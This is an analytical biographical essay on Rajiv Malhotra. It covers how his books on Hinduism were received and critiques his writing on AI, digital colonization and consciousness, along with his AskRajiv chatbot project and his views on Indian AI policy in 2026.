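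HarperCollins India published a revised edition in 2016. Malhotra removed most references to Nicholson, rewrote the eighth chapter around Indian sources, and explained where he and Nicholson disagreed. Nicholson argues that Hindu thinkers gradually came to see their schools as parts of one tradition, mainly between the 12th and 16th centuries. Malhotra calls this a "synthetic unity", assembled from separate parts, and holds that the real unity existed from the Vedic beginnings.

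In the new edition, Malhotra says he had wrongly assumed that Nicholson meant the same kind of unity as he did. He had relied on Nicholson's book about 30 times without grasping its main argument, which is awkward for a writer whose method begins with stating the other side's position accurately.

### Reception of the books

Several scholars describe Malhotra as influential without endorsing his arguments. Kurien puts him at the forefront of American Hindu efforts to challenge Eurocentrism in universities. John Hinnells, the British historian of religions who edited *The Routledge Companion to the Study of Religion*, describes him as leading one faction among Hindus who criticize how scholars study Hinduism.

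Specialists gave *Being Different* serious attention, including a panel at the American Academy of Religion in 2012. In his review, *The Issue of Not Being Different Enough* (2012), Gerald Larson, an authority on Indian philosophy, welcomed the challenge to Western assumptions but thought that Malhotra neglected the differences among Indian traditions. Robert Yelle, another historian of religions, raised a similar objection. These differences are large. For example, most Buddhists deny that there is a permanent self, an idea central to Vedanta. Malhotra replied that he had never claimed the traditions were the same, only that they share an underlying "integral unity", which is a weaker claim and harder to test.

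Brian Pennington, who studies the history of Hinduism, was harsher, calling the work "ahistorical" in 2013 and saying that it reduced both Christian and Indian traditions to "mere cartoons of themselves". In *Indra's Net*, Malhotra traces the book's central image, a net with a jewel at each knot reflecting all the others, to the Atharva Veda, a Hindu scripture from around 1000 BC. In the scripture's hymn about the net, the god Indra uses it to trap enemies, though one verse compares it to the whole world. But the jewels come from later Buddhist texts, and Alexander Owens has argued that Malhotra's version depends on a Western scholar's account of Chinese Buddhism.

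Doug Oman, who works on religion and health, gave the same book a friendlier review in 2016. He found errors of detail but thought it corrected an imbalance in how scholars present modern Hinduism. He particularly liked Malhotra's idea of Hinduism as an "open architecture", which can take in new practices without a central authority, and suggested that researchers could test it.

The most damaging criticism came from Anantanand Rambachan, a Hindu theologian and professor at St. Olaf College in Minnesota. *Indra's Net* devotes a chapter to him and accuses him of fragmenting Hinduism. Rambachan had studied for three years with Swami Dayananda, a teacher of Advaita, the school of Vedanta that holds the self and ultimate reality to be one. In a long reply in 2015, he listed 13 "myths" about his work and said that Malhotra had credited Dayananda with the view that liberation requires ritual action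 as well as knowledge. Both Dayananda and Shankara, the school's most important philosopher, rejected that view. Rambachan shared Malhotra's wish for Hindu unity, but thought theologians could argue with one another without endangering it.

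## The turn to artificial intelligence

By his own account, Malhotra returned to AI around 2016, the year he published *The Battle for Sanskrit*. He told Abhivardhan and Bhattacharyya in 2021 that he had wanted to update his knowledge, and his reasons mostly concerned India. He thought India was about ten years behind the United States and China. It had trained plenty of engineers, but many did low-level work, and foreign companies owned the resulting intellectual property. He was also unhappy with India's data protection policy and thought the country had not grasped how foreign AI could threaten its security.

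He gave a more philosophical reason elsewhere in the interview, which the Infinity Foundation reprinted. He said he had wondered all his life whether the universe is an algorithm and, if so, where beauty and emotion fit in. He was still asking this in 2025.

He seems to have returned to AI mainly by reading and talking to people. In Infinity Foundation's *The 5 Battlegrounds*, a set of extracts from his AI book, he describes his research on India as "numerous conversations with thought leaders" and a study of the available reports. He doesn't mention building or testing an AI system. He also told the interviewers that he had personally warned Yogi Adityanath, chief minister of the state of Uttar Pradesh, against letting foreigners collect data at the Kumbh Mela, a vast Hindu pilgrimage. Adityanath allowed it anyway, which Malhotra called "a serious blunder". The journal's editors date the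 episode to 2017, but the first Kumbh under Adityanath's government took place in early 2019.

### The five battlegrounds

Malhotra wrote *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Power: 5 Battlegrounds* for general readers. Its publisher, Rupa, dates it to 1 January 2021, a week later than his website does. The first part, "Algorithm versus Being", covers four battlegrounds that concern the whole world, and the second covers India.

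- Jobs: Malhotra expects mass unemployment, because AI is spreading too fast for workers in mid-career to retrain.
- World domination: the United States and China are using AI to build new empires, and other countries risk becoming their dependants.
- Agency: digital platforms learn people's emotional weaknesses and exploit them, until users let machines make their choices.
- The self: technologists who regard a human being as a bundle of algorithms undermine the belief in a deeper self.
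- India: poor schooling, a huge population and reliance on foreign technology leave the country badly exposed on all these fronts.

Malhotra accepts economists' usual answer to fears of automation, that earlier machines destroyed some jobs but eventually made everyone richer, but he argues that AI differs in speed and kind. Farms mechanized over several generations, so the children of farm workers could move into factories, and the machines of the time did not replace judgement or creativity. As evidence of speed, he notes that the telephone took 75 years to reach 50 million users and the mobile phone only 12. But people can buy a phone much faster than an employer can reorganize a workforce. He makes a stronger point about geography, which is that new AI jobs tend to appear in places like Silicon Valley and Bengaluru and go to the well educated, so they do little for a laid-off worker elsewhere.

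The chapter on agency contains his most quoted phrase, "happy morons". Malhotra describes a platform that shows users various stimuli, records their reactions, builds a model to predict their behaviour, and uses the model to choose what to show next. This is a fair description of how social media feeds work. He calls the result "digital slavery", which would require the targeting to be extremely effective. Part of his evidence is Facebook's own marketing, and a company that sells advertisements has an incentive to exaggerate its influence.

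The battle for the self is the most original part of the book and the hardest to assess. Malhotra contrasts scientific reductionism with Vedanta. A reductionist breaks a person down into biological algorithms, finds no self in any of them, and concludes that the self is a useful fiction that helped our ancestors survive. A follower of Vedanta also dissolves the everyday ego, but then finds a permanent self beneath it, the *Atman*. Malhotra explains the contrast clearly but gives a sceptic little reason to prefer the Vedantic answer. That answer also conflicts with the views of his Buddhist allies, most of whom reject a permanent self.

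Malhotra also argues that humanism is defeating itself. Liberals put human free will at the centre of politics and economics, he says, but the science that flourished under them has produced machines that can manipulate the will. His conclusion about humanism follows only if people really do hand over their choices, so it depends on his doubtful claim about digital slavery.

### Digital colonization

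Digital colonization is Malhotra's term for a country's dependence on foreign powers that control its data, platforms and AI. He thinks the dependence reinforces itself. People give their data to a foreign platform, whose owner uses it to improve the algorithms, and the better service brings in profits that pay for more research. A country that starts late falls further behind until it gives up and becomes "a virtual colony".

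Malhotra also sees a colonial pattern in the data trade, in which poor countries export raw data for nothing and import the products that foreigners make from it. Indian nationalists similarly complained that Britain took India's cotton and sold back the cloth. His example is Zimbabwe, which gave the Chinese company CloudWalk facial recognition data on its citizens in return for surveillance technology. He also cites a 2019 United Nations report, which found that American and Chinese companies accounted for 90 per cent of the market value of the world's 70 largest digital platforms.

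He likens the big technology companies to the East India Company, the private trading firm that came to tax and govern much of India. He concedes that they have no armies, but this difference matters more than he acknowledges. In June 2020, six months before the book came out, India banned TikTok and dozens of other Chinese apps almost overnight, which no Indian ruler in 1800 could have done to the East India Company.

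The media scholars Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias had made a similar argument in a 2019 book on "data colonialism." Malhotra puts more of the blame on the colonized. He complains that Indian founders sell out to foreign buyers, as when Google bought the AI start-ups Halli Labs and Sigmoid Labs, and that Indian officials give data away because they don't know what it is worth.

In the 2021 interview, Malhotra proposed a remedy based on the rules for traditional medicine. If a drug company develops a medicine from a plant that an Amazonian community has long used, the community can claim a share of the proceeds. He wants the same for people whose data improves an algorithm. The idea is attractive, but a model learns from millions of people at once, and it is very hard to say what any one group contributed. A chemist, by contrast, can show which plant a molecule came from. Malhotra would prefer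 that India keep the data and invite five or ten of its own universities to bid for the work.

### Old themes and technical knowledge

Much of the book continues Malhotra's earlier campaigns. He describes Indology as an early form of data surveillance, in which the British studied Indians to govern them. He argues that American South Asian studies continued this work after the Second World War, and that Facebook and Google now do it with better tools. This history is one-sided, because many of the leading 19th-century Indologists were Germans, whose country ruled no part of India.

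Malhotra extends his earlier criticism of Western universalism to AI training data. He says that algorithms learn about Indian communities from Western studies and so treat European experience as normal for everyone. He also complains that most reports on AI in India take a framework from Western analysts and add Indian statistics. The complaint is reasonable, though his own chapters on jobs and geopolitics rely on Bain, PricewaterhouseCoopers and Oxford Economics.

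Malhotra is harder on Indians in his writing on artificial intelligence than in his books about Western scholars. Balakrishnan reported that he had taken Vidura, the truthful counsellor in the Mahabharata, as his model. In a video for Manushi, an Indian journal, Malhotra "stress-tested" India at three levels, physical, psychological and karmic, which correspond to the three bodies of a person in Vedanta. He compares the software industry to a contractor who brings villagers from Bihar to a building site in Delhi. The workers earn more than they would at home, but when the building is finished they don't own a single brick. He also denies that the popularity of yoga gives India any real power. He says some people advised him not to write about all this, for fear of upsetting Indian readers.

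His technical training shows mainly in the first chapter, which surveys machine learning and its uses, and in scattered remarks elsewhere. In the interview he explained that nobody can print out a learning system's reasoning because the system has drawn on too many examples, which is a good explanation for a lay audience. He then said that such an algorithm will work differently tomorrow because it will have new data. This is true of some systems, but many stay fixed until their makers retrain them.

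Malhotra discusses a plan by the Indian telecoms company Reliance Jio to build a smartphone operating system with Google, based on Android. He asks whether Jio would control the source code, without which its version would soon be obsolete. The question fits his software background but slightly misses the problem, because Android's core code is open for anyone to copy. Google keeps its power over Android through its apps, its app store and its control of new versions.

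His comments on artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, have held up better. He said in 2021 that it was "not as far away as many people might think" and would arrive gradually. He was more worried about practical systems that companies were starting to keep closed. He was less accurate about augmented-reality goggles, which he expected both Facebook and Apple to release in 2022. Apple's headset went on sale in 2024.

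None of this needs much more than an undergraduate's knowledge of computing and some up-to-date reading. In the published extracts, he supports the argument about labour and intellectual property with reports and analogies, though he could also have drawn on his years as an owner of IT companies.

### What reviewers made of his expertise

Reviewers disagreed widely about Malhotra's competence. The Forbes columnist objected to the book's equation of AI with deep learning. The columnist also objected to its description of big data as a "foundational concept" of AI, since many useful systems learn from small, specialized data sets. The columnist thought the chapters on jobs and world domination were the best and the chapter on the self was the weakest, calling it "too metaphysical for my taste". The review appeared on LinkedIn on 26 January 2021, according to Infinity Foundation's *Reviews &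 Media Coverage*. The columnist explained that the Forbes column is about the United States, so the book's focus on India had kept it out.

The columnist seems to have missed a serious mistake. The review quotes the book as saying that Google received more than 10,000 requests for user data from the American government in one year and "decided to comply 93 times". The columnist then asks what chance smaller countries have if Google can ignore Washington. But Google's own figures for 2011 show over 12,000 American requests and a compliance rate of 93 per cent. Either Malhotra or the columnist apparently mistook the percentage for the number of requests granted, and Google seems to have usually done what Washington asked.

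Balakrishnan, who founded the Indian web portal Rediff, considered the book "worth a careful read" because Malhotra had a computer science degree and had worked in information technology. He summarized the argument without testing the technical parts. A reviewer in the Indian science journal *Current Science* praised Malhotra more strongly, calling him "a distinguished expert in physics and computer science" with an impeccable command of the issues. The reviewer cites no research by Malhotra in either field, and the description seems to inflate his official biography.

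The same reviewer noted that Malhotra uses "AI" for a range of technologies, including quantum computing, semiconductors and 5G, whereas another critic found his definition too narrow. Both could be right if he explains AI as deep learning in the first chapter and then uses the term for modern technology in general. That would do little harm to his argument about national power, which also covers chips and networks. It would weaken his job forecasts more, because 5G, if it threatens any workers, threatens different ones from deep learning.

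Uday Kamath, an AI specialist who has written several books on the subject, endorsed *AI & The Future of Power* on its sales page, writing that it would suit both non-experts and "inquisitive technologists". He mainly praised its treatment of psychology, social media and developing countries. Such endorsements are selective, since publishers don't print unfavourable ones. No reply from Malhotra to the Forbes columnist was found, but his website reprints the review, including its criticism.

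### The essays and the writing on consciousness

Malhotra relied on other people's expertise for his next book on the subject, *The Power of Future Machines*. In it, Malhotra, Sudarshan and Sastry (2023) collected essays that apply the five battlegrounds to policy, warfare and free speech. T. N. Sudarshan is a computer scientist who works in AI, and Manogna Sastry has a master's degree from the Indian Institute of Astrophysics. Malhotra's chapter consists of conversations about the earlier book. An article in the Hindu nationalist weekly Organiser, also titled *The Power Of Future Machines*, reported Sudarshan as saying that about 100 authors had contributed, which is hard to reconcile with the book's nine chapters.

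The volume suggests that the AI book had found readers in the Indian army. The contents list in Infinity Foundation's *The Power of Future Machines* (2024) includes a discussion of the five battlegrounds by the Army Training Command and an essay on national security by Lieutenant General P. J. S. Pannu. Pannu also attended the launch at Hindu College in Delhi, as did a retired major general and a colonel from the defence ministry, according to Infinity Foundation's *Tech specialists talk about new book The Power of Future Machines*. Another contributor, the geopolitical analyst Velina Tchakarova, is less gloomy than Malhotra and argues, according to Organiser's summary, that India's population, engineers and government support could make it a major AI power.

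Malhotra has meanwhile written more about consciousness. He told The Literature Today that the subject had occupied him for two decades, and that the AI book raised the possibility of artificial consciousness "as distinct from artificial intelligence". In the book he argues that a machine can behave intelligently, and even imitate a living thing, without being conscious. This distinction lets him take forecasts of powerful AI seriously while keeping the Vedantic view that consciousness is more basic than matter. *The Battle for Consciousness Theory*, published later, defends Sri Aurobindo against Ken Wilber and has little to do with computers. It discusses Aurobindo's theory of involution and evolution, in which the divine enters the material world and gradually reveals itself there.

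### Algorithms and karma

In his April 2025 anniversary speech, which the Infinity Foundation summarized in its booklet, Malhotra tried to join physics, computing and Hindu thought in one scheme. Physicists describe causes and effects by mathematical laws, which he calls "nature's algorithms", and computer scientists study algorithms themselves. In his account, karma is also causation, but it includes things the senses can't detect and continues from one life to the next.

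He then turned to free will, saying that people are less free the more easily an algorithm can predict what they do, and that spiritual practice can release them from predictable behaviour. He also said that much of the body runs like an algorithm, which is why medicine works, but that a person also has a part no algorithm can capture.

The scheme connects his three careers, but it has two weak points. Physicists can test their laws because the laws specify what should happen and when. Malhotra gives no comparable rule for karma, so calling both causation doesn't make karma more scientific. Predictability is also a poor measure of freedom. An honest shopkeeper predictably gives the right change, yet does so freely, while someone who decides everything by tossing a coin is unpredictable but hardly more free. Malhotra's worry makes more sense when applied to manipulation, where a company predicts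 a weakness to exploit it.

### AskRajiv

Malhotra's one documented AI project since his student days is AskRajiv, a system that draws on his books to answer questions. In March 2025 he told supporters in Delhi that his ideas and his way of answering questions existed in print, and that he wanted people to be able to consult them "after I am gone". The foundation describes the tool as a personalized guide to his body of work.

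Others did the technical work, including two volunteers Malhotra named as Ravindra and Santi and described as AI experts in the industry. Ravindra had spent three years on the project, so he must have started before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. By March 2025 two books had been added to the system, and the plan was to demonstrate it in April with three, *Breaking India*, *Being Different* and *Snakes in the Ganga*, but not the AI book. The foundation launched AskRajiv at a private dinner in Malhotra's house on the second day of its anniversary celebrations.

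Malhotra told the Delhi audience that the task was difficult because AI systems "hallucinate and they keep telling you things that are not correct", which he said they had learnt somewhere else. That is partly right. A language model learns from an enormous amount of text before anyone shows it a particular author's books, and it may answer from that text instead of the books. But it can also invent a quotation or a page number.

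Developers commonly reduce the problem by having the system look up relevant passages first and answer from those. Malhotra's phrase "trained on my books" could mean this or adjusting the model itself. The foundation doesn't specify which in its account of the launch, or name the underlying model. If Ravindra built AskRajiv on an American or Chinese model, as many small developers do, it would be an example of the dependence Malhotra warns about. The account also includes no test of the answers. A test would be useful because people could easily mistake a made-up quotation from Malhotra for a real one after his death.

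### Statements in 2026

Malhotra's message has changed little since 2021. On 28 April 2026 his podcast featured *India's Sovereignty in a Changing World Order*, a discussion with the former diplomat Kanwal Sibal and the entrepreneur Sankrant Sanu. According to the episode description, Malhotra argued that India lacks its own research and intellectual property and faces digital colonization by a "US-China duopoly". The speakers compared Indian engineers to sepoys, the Indian soldiers who served the British. Their example was now global capability centres, offices where multinationals employ Indian staff directly and own the staff's inventions, rather than outsourcing firms.

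Malhotra's claim in a 2021 interview that India was ten years behind was a rough estimate. He also spoke of 10 to 15 years in the same interview, and did not explain how he measured the gap. In December 2025 India's Press Information Bureau reported that India ranked third in the world for AI competitiveness in Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool, although CESCUBE's *AI and the Securitization of Critical Infrastructure* (2026) notes that India still depends on foreign chips.

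Indian policy has also moved towards some of what Malhotra wanted. The government supports home-grown models such as Sarvam AI's, and sovereignty over AI was a theme of the summit that drew 300,000 people to New Delhi in February 2026, as Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* reports. Gateway House's *India's quest for sovereign AI* (2026) describes a shift from adopting digital technology to "digital swaraj", or self-rule, a word also used in Malhotra's podcast. Many Indians had been calling for this, and these accounts do not attribute the policy to him.
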